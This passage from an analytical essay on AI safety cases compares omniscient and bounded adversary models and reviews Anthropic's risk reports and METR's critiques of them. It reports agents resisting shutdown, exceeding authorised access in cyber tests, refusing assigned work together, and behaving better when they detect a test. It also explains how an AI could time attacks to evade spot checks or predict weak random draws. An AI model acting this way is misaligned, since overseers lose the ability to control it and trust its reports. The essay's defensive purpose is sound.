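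A program can also leak information by failing to finish. Developers often count this as a leak of one bit, since the program either stops or doesn't, but Askarov, Hunt and colleagues argue that the program can leak more if it produces output while it runs. For example, a program could print 1, 2, 3 and so on, and hang when it reaches the number of the uninspected batch. Anyone who sees the last number printed can then tell which batch is uninspected.

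The defence can block both of these routes by releasing a single answer at a fixed time, and replacing it with a standard error message if the program hasn't finished. Each answer is then yes, no or error, so ten answers can form 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different messages, or nearly 16 bits. That is enough to reveal which of ten batches the defence skipped, but an AI trying to guess a random 128-bit key in one attempt would still succeed with probability below 2⁻¹¹².

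## Whether the limits hold for current AI systems

A proof about a bounded adversary applies to an AI system only if the proof's information limits hold for that system. An analyst can enforce a limit by engineering, for example by running the AI on a machine with no network connection, or infer it from what the AI has so far failed to do. The table gives the enforced and inferred versions of four common limits.

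| Limit | Enforced by engineering | Inferred from observed inability |
|---|---|---|
| The AI cannot tell tests from real work | The defence picks what to check only after the AI has finished | The AI has guessed badly when asked |
| It carries nothing from one session to the next | It can't write to anything that a later session can read | Nobody has seen it use traces of earlier sessions |
| Copies do not share information | They run on separate machines with no channel between them | Transcripts show no coordination |
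| It cannot learn the hidden draw | The draw comes from physical noise after the AI has acted | Nobody has managed to predict the generator |

An enforced limit holds for any AI as long as the engineering works, and engineers can inspect the limit without the AI's cooperation. An inferred limit describes one AI under the conditions of one study. The next model may be more capable, and an AI that wants to cause harm may hide an ability until it is worth using.

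### Telling tests from real work

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well language models could tell tests from real use. They asked the models to judge whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from a test. Given one item from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test item as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and a group of humans scored 92%. Models and humans both did better on transcripts of agents using tools than on ordinary chats.

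Even this imperfect ability would help an attacker a great deal. In an earlier example, each task was secretly a test with probability 0.2, and the AI needed ten attacks on real tasks without hitting a test. An AI that couldn't tell the difference succeeded with probability 0.11. Suppose it now has a hunch about each task that is right 83% of the time, for tests and real tasks alike, and enough tasks that it can attack only when the hunch says "real". Each attack then hits a real task with probability

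0.8 · 0.83 / (0.8 · 0.83 + 0.2 · 0.17) ≈ 0.95,

and ten in a row do so with probability 0.61, if the hunches are independent.

Developers now also look for awareness of being tested that a model never mentions in its answers or written reasoning. Anthropic publishes its results in system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of such findings, Claude Mythos Preview considered, without saying so, that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite. For the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported evaluation awareness in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

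*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that the 43% counts only transcripts in which the model's awareness of being tested was linked to a concrete choice it made. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. Only scores of 6 or more, which require such a link, count towards the figure. A model that recognises a test and carries on as usual scores lower, so the 43% isn't the share of tests the model recognised. The 29% for Mythos Preview counted transcripts in which the model merely considered that it might be in a test, so the two figures don't form a trend.

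According to the critique, confusing wording and incomplete results leave it unclear how common the awareness is, and Anthropic barely estimates how it changes the model's behaviour. By definition, the awareness shaped some choice in each counted transcript, but a reader can't tell whether it made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

Applying an information limit also requires knowing how often the model suspects a test during real work, which audits alone can't measure. Igor Ivanov, who designs alignment tests, argues that a model that always expects tests is not much of a problem, as long as it can't tell them from everything else. Putting 43% into the earlier example, where the AI attacks only when it doesn't suspect a test, shows how much this matters.

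| When the AI suspects a test | Chance that an attack hits a real task | Chance that ten in a row do |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| In 43% of tests and 43% of real tasks | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| In 43% of tests and no real tasks | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| In 83% of tests and 17% of real tasks | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| In all tests and no real tasks | 1 | 1 |

An AI with no useful information and one that more than doubles its chance of success could therefore produce the same audit figure.

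Some experiments measure how test awareness affects models' behaviour. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 study of open-weight models, located internal activity associated with test awareness, then strengthened or weakened it to see how behaviour changed. The paper presents this as the first quantitative study of the question. Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. In a system-card passage quoted in a discussion on Ivanov's page, it reported that suppressing one representation of being tested moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Suppressing other representations, or random ones, had much smaller effects. Some of the model's good behaviour in those audits seems to have depended on its suspecting a test.

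*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) reports a simpler outside experiment, in which peralice placed models in an environment that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line that called it part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also tested how models behave when told about a test, not whether they can recognise one unaided.

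The formal bound is the same whether or not today's models change their behaviour when they detect a test, because the maximum already includes the strategy that best exploits whatever the AI can tell. Such changes do matter to anyone who uses good behaviour in tests as evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test by AISI. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of the test. If the models behaved better only because they recognised the test, the improvement may not carry over to deployment.

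Independent evaluators have also raised concerns about evaluation awareness. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, and recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that evaluators need access to a model's internals to deal with evaluation awareness that the model doesn't express.

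Training away a model's awareness of being tested may be difficult. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a training run from which the researchers had removed every example that showed such awareness. The model's awareness still rose. The talk attributes this to how developers now train models in general, not to a mistake by one or two companies.

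Building better tests is another approach. Ivanov reports making tests that models could not distinguish from production data. This is good evidence about those models, but it remains an inferred limit. Let T(x) be the probability of input x in a test and D(x) its probability in deployment. Someone who receives a test or a real task with equal odds, and has unlimited computing power, can tell which it is with probability

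1/2 + 1/4 · Σₓ |T(x) − D(x)|.

An experiment with a particular model gives only a lower bound on this number, because a better guesser may detect differences that the model missed.

The defence can bring the number down to exactly 1/2 by doing the real work first and choosing what to check afterwards. In the ten-batch example, the AI receives the same instructions whichever batch the defence will skip, so the instructions don't reveal which batch that is. The method suits checks on finished work, but not tests that offer an AI an artificial opportunity to do serious damage, because operators try not to offer such opportunities in real work.

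### Traces between sessions

An agent's memory depends on the software around its language model, and developers now often provide it. Since September 2025, Anthropic has offered a tool that lets Claude read and write files that persist between sessions.

Long projects depend on such files. In cryptography research that Anthropic published in July 2026, Claude Mythos Preview began one session by reading earlier agents' findings and critiques of their work. It found the central idea for a new attack and wrote a report, which later agents used to finish the work. Such agents have recall even if each session starts with an empty transcript.

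Removing the files may not be enough. In March 2026 Anthropic described an unexpected form of memory it had found while testing Claude on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Some commercial websites automatically create a permanent public page for each search, with the search terms in the page's address. Agents searching for parts of a question left such pages behind, and agents in later sessions came across them. The pages could show how an earlier agent had broken the question down or what it had guessed, though they didn't necessarily contain answers. One agent correctly concluded that several AI agents had worked on the same question before.

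Biologists call coordination through traces in a shared environment stigmergy, as when ants follow scent trails. The agents apparently left their traces by accident, and it is unclear whether reading them helped any of them find an answer. But a safety proof must account for how much information such traces could carry. A ten-word query from a vocabulary of 1,024 words can hold 100 bits, far more than the four bits needed to identify the uninspected batch in the ten-batch example. The traces can also weaken a second limit, because an agent that finds them has good reason to think it is being tested.

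This finding undermines an inferred limit more than an enforced one. An analyst who checked only the agents' own files would have concluded that the agents had no memory. Their web access looked read-only, but each search could also create a page. Anthropic found that blocking particular addresses didn't solve the problem, since other sites create pages in the same way. A saved copy of the web would enforce the limit if nothing from one session's searches reached the next, though the agents would then work with older information.

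### Test environments that were online by mistake

Disconnecting an agent from the internet would also remove these traces, but operators can be wrong about whether it is disconnected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude was told in its prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access. The machines actually had a live connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that supplied the test environments. Neither company noticed until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. In six of those runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

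The path to the internet was open, so the AI models had not broken out of anything. The error was in the modellers' description of the system, as with the shared disk in the five-state example. A model with an omniscient adversary would also have failed, because the connection gave the AI new actions as well as new information.

The first review also missed a set of runs with internet access, which Anthropic found while preparing transcripts for METR. These runs included a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

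The limit failed in every run with an open connection, whether or not Claude used it, so six runs out of 141,006 (about one in 23,500) is not the probability that the limit fails. The fraction also does not bound the risk from an AI that is trying to escape, because these models were trying to complete an assigned exercise.

The incidents also complicate the idea that uncertainty about tests makes an AI more careful, because an AI that wrongly believes it is in a test may do things that it would avoid if it knew the consequences were real. In these incidents, the models mistook real systems for simulated ones. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, but continued, in two cases because it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, but then convinced itself again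 that it was in a simulation. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic is cautious about comparing the three models because there are so few cases.

AISI's test of Mythos 5 also had internet access, but the evaluators had switched it on deliberately, so no information limit failed. In a case OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, its models left an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Enforced limits can therefore fail through undiscovered flaws as well as setup mistakes.

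Engineers can test for the second kind of failure directly. Anthropic concluded that checking every possible internet route before the tests began, and monitoring the logs in real time, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. A simple program that tries to reach an outside address provides evidence about the connection without requiring anyone to interpret an AI's behaviour. Evidence for an inferred limit is rarely so direct, because a model that doesn't use a route may just not have looked for one.

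### Copies with a shared notebook

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a case in which information spread quickly between agents, which is also recounted in a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026). Researchers had asked several agents to look for training data that could make a model misaligned and that human reviewers would probably not flag. The agents could act on their own and coordinated through a shared notebook. After three days, a human supervisor noticed that progress was slow. One agent had written in the notebook that it was uncomfortable evading safety monitoring, and the others had then also refused to continue.

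Many people will sympathise with the agent's objection, but Anthropic called the episode concerning because the same pattern on a larger scale could cause more serious problems. The episode matters to an analyst because one agent's note changed what the whole group did. Suppose ten agents each independently decide to stop with probability 0.01. The probability that all ten stop is then 10⁻²⁰. If a note from any one of them persuades the rest, that probability rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 0.1. A defence that relies on some agents to keep doing their jobs when others don't would be much weaker than the first calculation suggests.

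The episode shows that copies with a free-text channel can behave like a single player, and an analyst should model them that way. It doesn't show that isolated copies can communicate, because the researchers had provided the notebook.

In a second case from the risk report, Anthropic assigned several Mythos 5 agents to solve mathematics problems and unintentionally put them in an environment where they shared files, tools and a limited budget for calls to outside services. Agents shut down others that were using the same resources and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. These agents were competing, but the shared environment would also have allowed them to collude. An analyst who had assumed separate environments would have been wrong in both cases.

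Operators also have reasons to let copies communicate. During the July 2026 cryptography research, two Claude agents examined the same attack idea. One dismissed it as infeasible, the other found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed. Isolating them might have prevented a useful result, so a safety case that depends on isolation may conflict with how operators want to use the system.

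The reviews of the cybersecurity incidents provide some evidence on the other side. Anthropic's account of the six runs from July mentions no messages or joint plans between them, and the company saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. This is weak evidence that copies can't coordinate, because the runs were separate attempts at set exercises and the models had little reason to look for one another. The later scan of 481 million transcripts searched for signs of internet access, not coordination, so it provides little evidence about whether agents were exchanging information.

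The incidents also show that copies of a model can act alike without any channel between them. In four separate runs of one test with the same instructions, Opus 4.7 failed to reach the fictional company it was supposed to attack, then found and attacked a real company with the same name. A defence may therefore need to give isolated copies different, unpredictable observations, as with the randomly set clocks in an earlier example, even if engineers are certain that the copies can't exchange messages.

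### Predicting the hidden draw

In October 2026 a team at Anthropic solved a puzzle about some of the most widely used numbers in cryptography. In 2000 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published a set of elliptic curves that computers use to sign and encrypt data. Each curve came from a 20-byte seed number, and nobody had explained where the seeds came from. According to one story, Jerry Solinas of the US National Security Agency (NSA) had made the seeds from English sentences that he later forgot. Some people suspected that the agency had chosen the seeds to create a hidden weakness.

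Valsorda explains in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) that the seeds actually came from drand48, a standard random number generator, which someone had started from the computer's clock. Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer, wrote a separate program that reproduced the seeds. For example, the seed for the curve P-256 was the 1,842nd candidate from a generator started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

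The generator stores a 48-bit number X and replaces it at each step with

X′ = (25,214,903,917 · X + 11) mod 2⁴⁸.

This rule is deterministic, so anyone who knows X can calculate every later output. Starting the generator from the clock makes X easy to find. Two years contain only about 63 million seconds, or 2²⁶, far fewer than the 2¹⁶⁰ possible values of a 20-byte seed. Valsorda allows for 16 candidates from each starting time, which gives only about 30 bits of freedom. That would have left the NSA too little choice to search for a seed with a rare weakness, which is reassuring for users of the curves. But the same small number of possibilities would be a serious problem for a defence that used such a generator for its hidden draws.

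Suppose the defence in the ten-batch example seeds drand48 with the clock time, in seconds, at some point in 2026 and uses it to choose which batch to skip each day. The AI knows the method and learns each day's result in the evening. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so there are that many possible seeds, and each result rules out roughly nine in ten of those remaining. After ten days, the expected number of wrong seeds that still fit the results is about 0.003, and the AI can then predict every later draw. In the formal model, the draws were never independent, even though each day's results looked random.

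The NIST seeds were public, and nobody was using them to keep anything secret. Their recovery shows the danger of a poor generator, but not that an AI can predict a sound one. If a generator starts from 128 bits of physical noise, a computer that tried 10¹⁸ starting values a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. An AI could still predict the output if the generator had a mathematical flaw, and the cryptography research that Anthropic published in July 2026 is more relevant to that risk.

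Claude Mythos Preview's first result was a faster attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, working with one researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography. The attack reduced the expected work of breaking HAWK-256, a small version, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. The Hacker News (2026) reports an expected running time of about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Larger versions remained impractical to attack.

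The second result concerned AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's data and that some standard random number generators use internally. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds. The model made the best attacks on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The improved attack doesn't work on the full cipher, and it is still completely impractical because the earlier work it builds on requires encrypting 2¹⁰⁵ inputs chosen by the attacker. Other results were similar. An attack on the cipher LEA recovers a key in under an hour on a desktop computer, but only for 13 of its 24 rounds.

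These attacks don't undermine a generator based on full AES. Breaking HAWK would let an attacker forge signatures, which could matter if a defence used them to authenticate approvals, but it wouldn't reveal a random draw. The results make it riskier to assume that a newer or less studied design is secure just because nobody has broken it yet. Anthropic notes that within one year, language models went from failing to cryptanalyse even the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that years of expert review had missed.

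The AES work also shows that an evaluator can easily mistake reluctance for inability. In the first runs, Claude concluded that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher and didn't seriously try. The researcher replied that models tend to give up on the problem because they think it is impossible. Claude then reorganised the work to search for new ideas, and after a few more messages of encouragement it found the central idea of the attack. An evaluator who had stopped after the first runs would have recorded that the model couldn't improve the attack. As far as anyone knows, Claude wasn't hiding its ability, but a model that was hiding it would have produced a similar record.

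A defence can avoid relying on such records by making the draw from physical noise after the AI has delivered its work. The AI then cannot compute the draw from what it has already seen, so the limit holds even for the bounded adversary with unlimited computing power. A defence that has to draw earlier can use a secure random number generator, hide the generator's internal state from the AI and state the assumption about computing power in the safety case. In either case, engineers have to check that the machine uses the noise source they intended. A generator that falls back on the clock when that source is unavailable would have the same weakness as the NIST seeds, and its output would not look suspicious.

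## Choosing an adversary model for a safety case

Engineers can test a noise source, but they can't be sure they have thought of every way an AI might learn the draw. A safety case has to include the remaining doubt about each information limit in its risk estimate.

### Assumptions and defeaters

Writers often divide AI safety cases into claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. Evidence establishes facts that readers can trust, and an argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim.

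In the ten-batch example, the main claim is that the AI does harm with probability at most 1/10. The argument is the calculation over uniform strategies, which depends on three smaller claims: inspection catches every spoiled batch, the draw is uniform, and the AI can't learn the draw before it delivers. Evidence for the third claim might include the code that makes the draw after delivery and the test records of the noise source.

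A defeater is a reason the argument could fail even if all this evidence is genuine. The code might be correct but running on a machine that falls back on the clock, or a log might reveal the draw. In Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in 2021, safety case writers look for defeaters themselves and either answer each one or record it as a remaining doubt. The aim is "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no realistic new information would overturn the conclusion.

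*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) adds a search for "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that are false but useful. The test is whether they are true enough for the decision at hand. Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products, and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found that such simplifications are present however uncertain the subject is.

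Both adversary models are simplifications, since no AI knows everything and few are perfectly ignorant of what the analyst wants to hide. The omniscient model overstates what the AI knows, so a safety property proved under it also holds for an AI that knows less, provided the model's list of possible moves is complete. The bounded model can understate the risk, so anyone who uses it in a safety case has to state how much more the AI might know than the model assumes, and what would happen if it did.

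### The combined bound

Let b be the greatest probability of harm if the information limit holds, and w the greatest probability if it fails. Let f be the probability that it fails. Nobody knows f exactly, but the evidence may show that it is at most some number q. Then

P(harm) ≤ (1 − f)b + fw = b + f(w − b) ≤ b + q(w − b) = (1 − q)b + qw.

The second inequality holds because f ≤ q and b ≤ w. We know b ≤ w because extra knowledge never lowers the greatest harm an adversary can cause. If nobody has calculated w, the analyst can set it to 1.

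| Risk if the limit holds, b | Chance that the limit fails, q | Risk if it fails, w | Combined bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.145 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.010001 |

The first row could describe the ten-batch defence. Most of its bound comes from the ordinary chance that the AI guesses right, so better inspections would still help. In the second row, almost all of the bound comes from doubt about the limit. Lowering b from one in a million to one in a billion would leave the total at about 0.01, but better evidence that halved q would halve the total.

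*Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, develops this reasoning for arguments that some catastrophe is extremely unlikely, such as the argument that particle collisions at the Large Hadron Collider would not destroy the Earth. If an argument gives a probability of one in a billion, but one in a thousand arguments of that quality contains a serious mistake, the probability of a mistake matters far more than the calculated figure.

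The problem is worse with an adversary. If the physicists had been wrong about black holes, the Earth would probably still have been safe, because nothing was trying to exploit their mistake. An adversarial AI will exploit a failed limit if it can, so w may well be close to 1.

The formula also gives a precise meaning to "true enough". If the operators can tolerate a risk of p, with p between b and w, the limit is good enough when

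q ≤ (p − b)/(w − b).

With b = 0.1, w = 1 and p = 0.12, q can be at most about 0.022. An analyst who can't defend a specific value of q can still publish this threshold and let the decision-maker judge whether the evidence supports a q that low.

The formula can understate the risk when the failure of a limit is related to the draw it protects. Suppose a log reveals the draw if the defence skips batch 4, and otherwise shows nothing. The limit fails with probability 0.1, so the formula gives 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.19. But an AI that finds nothing in the log can rule out batch 4 and guess correctly among the other nine with probability 1/9. The true risk is 0.1 + 0.9 · 1/9 = 0.2.

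The slightly larger bound b + q holds even in such cases. An AI that never had access to the log could always act as this one does when the log shows nothing, so harm without a failure has total probability at most b, and the failures add at most q.

Many safety cases need several limits to hold at once. If a proof depends on four limits and each fails with probability at most 0.02, the probability that at least one fails is at most 0.08, whether or not the failures are related. Sometimes either of two limits would be enough. The probability that both fail is then at most 0.0004 if the failures are independent. Without evidence of independence, the analyst can claim only that it is at most 0.02, because a single badly configured network could defeat both limits.

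### Estimating q when the AI may be looking for a way round

For some failures, q is an ordinary failure rate. If a noise source passes all of 300 independent tests, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, because a source that failed more often would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests.

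This kind of evidence is much weaker for a design flaw. If the AI has an overlooked route to the draw, it can use that route every time once it has found it. Running the system for another thousand days with an AI that isn't looking for such a route provides hardly any evidence that none exists. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely a search would have been to find the route if there were one.

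For example, engineers might start with a 10% probability that an overlooked route exists. They search and find nothing. If the search had a 90% chance of finding any route that existed, the probability falls to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.9), or about 0.011. If it had a 10% chance, the probability falls only to about 0.091. If the engineers asked an untrusted AI to do the searching, it might conceal what it found, so its failure to report anything should not lower the probability.

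The safe assumption is that the AI will find any route that exists, because it may search better than the engineers did. In that case, q is the probability the engineers still assign to a route existing. It is a judgement, and two competent teams could reasonably disagree about it by a factor of ten. A safety case should give the reasons for the chosen value and show how the conclusion changes if that value is wrong.

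The AI may also get many attempts. If a limit has a 0.001 probability of failing each day, independently of other days, the probability that it fails at least once in a year is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 0.31. An AI that can tell when the limit has failed could work honestly until then, so a long record of good work is no evidence that q is small. For the same reason, q has to bound the probability of failure for any strategy the AI might follow.

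A small q is usually easier to justify for an enforced limit than for an inferred one, because an inferred limit also requires the claim that the AI would have revealed the ability if it had it. That claim may be the hardest part of the safety case to defend.

### Arguments for an omniscient adversary

If the analyst assumes an omniscient adversary, they don't need to make any of these judgements about q. The proof then has fewer defeaters, and none of them concerns what the AI has learned, remembered or hidden. The proof also remains valid if the AI model changes.

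The omniscient model also assumes that the modeller has listed all the AI's moves. Anthropic's supposedly offline test environments show that this assumption can fail. If m is the probability that the model omits a relevant move, the omniscient bound should be w + m. But a bounded adversary has the same moves, so its bound becomes b + q + m. Since m is added to both bounds, the comparison depends on whether b + q is smaller than w.

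If a defence inspects all ten batches, w is zero, and a bounded analysis cannot give a lower figure. If it inspects only nine, w is 1, while b + q is 0.15 when q is 0.05. It therefore makes sense to start with the omniscient analysis. If w is tolerable, the analyst can stop there without studying what the AI knows.

The more serious objection is that many useful systems will fail the test. Systems with defences designed to be safe for any output from a language model have completed considerably fewer tasks, and spot checks don't count towards safety under the omniscient model. If a company can't meet the standard, it may deploy the AI without any proof. Supporters of the strict model can fairly answer that a company's impatience is not evidence of safety, but this answer works only if someone can stop the deployment. Otherwise, a weaker proof with honestly stated assumptions could prevent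 more harm than a strict one that nobody uses.

### Arguments for a bounded adversary

Almost every secure computer system depends on limits to what an attacker knows. An omniscient adversary would have every password and cryptographic key, so a safety case that relies on either assumes that the adversary is not omniscient. On this view, an analyst cannot realistically reject all information limits and should ask which ones can be trusted enough to rely on.

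That argument is strong for limits like the secrecy of a random 128-bit key, which has a tiny b and rests on ciphers that experts have attacked for decades. It is much weaker for a limit such as "this model can't tell tests from real work". Both are assumptions about what the AI doesn't know, but a safety case shouldn't give them similar values of q just because they appear in the same place in the proof.

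Bounded models are also better guides to where to spend money, as in the ten-batch inspections. An information limit that fails slightly still bounds the risk, because a leak of k bits multiplies the risk by at most 2ᵏ. Suppose the bound b is 0.001 when the limit holds, a three-bit leak has probability 0.05, and a complete failure has probability 0.001, both independent of the draw. The overall bound is then 0.949 · 0.001 + 0.05 · 0.008 + 0.001 · 1, or about 0.0023. Treating every leak as a complete failure would give about 0.052.

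The main argument against bounded models is that their assumptions become less likely to hold as AI improves, often without any change to the system that would prompt a review. When a developer updates a model, an inferred limit can disappear even though the permissions, the network and the defence's code stay the same. Lee and colleagues point out that many organisations use AI models from external suppliers, who may update them outside the organisation's control. Barrett and colleagues add that these customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which developers don't currently make available. Without one, a customer can inspect its own network but has little basis for claiming that the supplier's model lacks an ability.

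### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's published risk assessments show how such claims work in practice. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the first one a risk report instead of a safety case, but it has the same basic structure of claims supported by evidence. The assessments examine whether a model with access to an organisation's systems could take actions of its own that contribute to a later catastrophe, and Anthropic's answers have become less reassuring over time.

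| Date | Models | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | low |

The April rating comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that by August the company's staff were using Model 2 heavily, including to write software and generate training data. An omniscient adversary with that much access could presumably do enormous damage, so any argument that this use is safe has to rely on what the model is unlikely or unable to do.

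The August argument starts with the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to deliberately undermine the company's checks on them. This claim limits the models' skill, whereas the bounded adversary of formal verification has unlimited skill but limited knowledge. In a safety case, both limits are assumptions with some probability of being false.

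Anthropic divides the risk by whether the misalignment is already known and, if it isn't, whether it would appear across many situations or only in particular ones. Each part of the risk is the product of three factors: the probability that the misalignment exists, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that nobody prevents. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this breakdown is true by definition. The sizes of the factors still need evidence.

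The factors are hard to estimate separately because they depend on the same assumption. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the claim about covert capabilities were false. In an invented example, each of the three factors is 0.01 if that claim is true and 0.5 if it is false, so the product is either one in a million or 0.125. A 5% probability that the claim is false then raises the overall figure to about 0.006, more than 6,000 times the one-in-a-million estimate. Multiplying three small numbers is therefore convincing only if the analyst has also considered what could make all three large at once.

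Much of the evidence for the claim comes from test results, which a model with strong covert capabilities might be able to distort. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its argument, along with the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes. Thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now and finds some reassurance in evidence from inside the models, but expects it to become less true over time. That seems fair, since the evidence supports the claim for these models more than it supports relying on it for the next ones.

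Anthropic considers it somewhat likely that someone would prevent catastrophic harm from unknown misalignment that appears across many situations. Thezvi also objects that the company should be less confident of this, because misalignment that is still unknown has already escaped detection. Anthropic argues that its eight paths to catastrophe cover the important possibilities. Thezvi replies that having answers to eight dangers it has prepared for is weak evidence about a danger it hasn't thought of. An incomplete list of moves has the same weakness, which a longer list would reduce but not remove.

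According to thezvi, the individual claims would support a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it was more uncertain. SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents. The two explanations are compatible, because the incidents gave good reason to doubt the argument. Raising the rating is consistent with the combined bound, since the stated risk shouldn't be lower than the risk from the argument being wrong. But because the ratings are words rather than numbers, readers can't tell whether one step up the scale was enough.

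### METR's reviews

METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while finding weaknesses in the arguments for them. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about misaligned reasoning that might go undetected because it was "instinctual".

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6, assesses each major claim separately. One claim was that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. METR was "uncertain" about this claim but accepted the overall risk rating.

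METR also found too little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do. Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its employees, which METR did not expect to catch worrying new abilities reliably. The company had made few falsifiable predictions about long tasks. Its evidence about the model's ability to conceal things was limited, and nobody had tried to bring it out with further training. The searches had found nothing, but METR doubted that they would have found the ability if it existed.

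METR based part of its confidence on evidence outside Anthropic's argument. By the time of the review, the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and METR said it would otherwise have been less confident. This record is reasonable evidence that the model doesn't misbehave often, but weak evidence that it isn't waiting for a rare opportunity.

Anthropic also told METR that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This slightly reduced METR's concern about that ability, but made METR slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in the other experiments. The reasoning resembles that of Ord and his co-authors, in that a mistake in one part of an argument is evidence about the reliability of the rest, even if correcting it lowers the estimated risk.

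Reviews of a different risk, that AI will dangerously speed up AI research, show how an inability claim can go out of date. METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's February 2026 conclusion that this risk was very low, but considered the evidence inadequate to establish it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that it had become less confident in its assessment of Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability. Tests that have become too easy to measure progress can't show when a model has gained an ability it was claimed to lack. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed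 Anthropic's early warning threshold.

How much a review adds to the evidence depends on what the reviewers could see. For the November review, Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions. A review based only on a report can expose bad reasoning, but it can do little to reduce doubt about what the models can do, because it adds no new measurements.

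### Mixed designs

An operator can use more than one adversary model for a system. Anthropic's pilot report (2025) noted that evidence of inability is more reassuring about long covert plans than about single actions. Its August report also treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. Thezvi is unconvinced by the argument that the company would limit the damage if a model copied itself to outside computers, and inability claims are least reassuring for this sort of harm.

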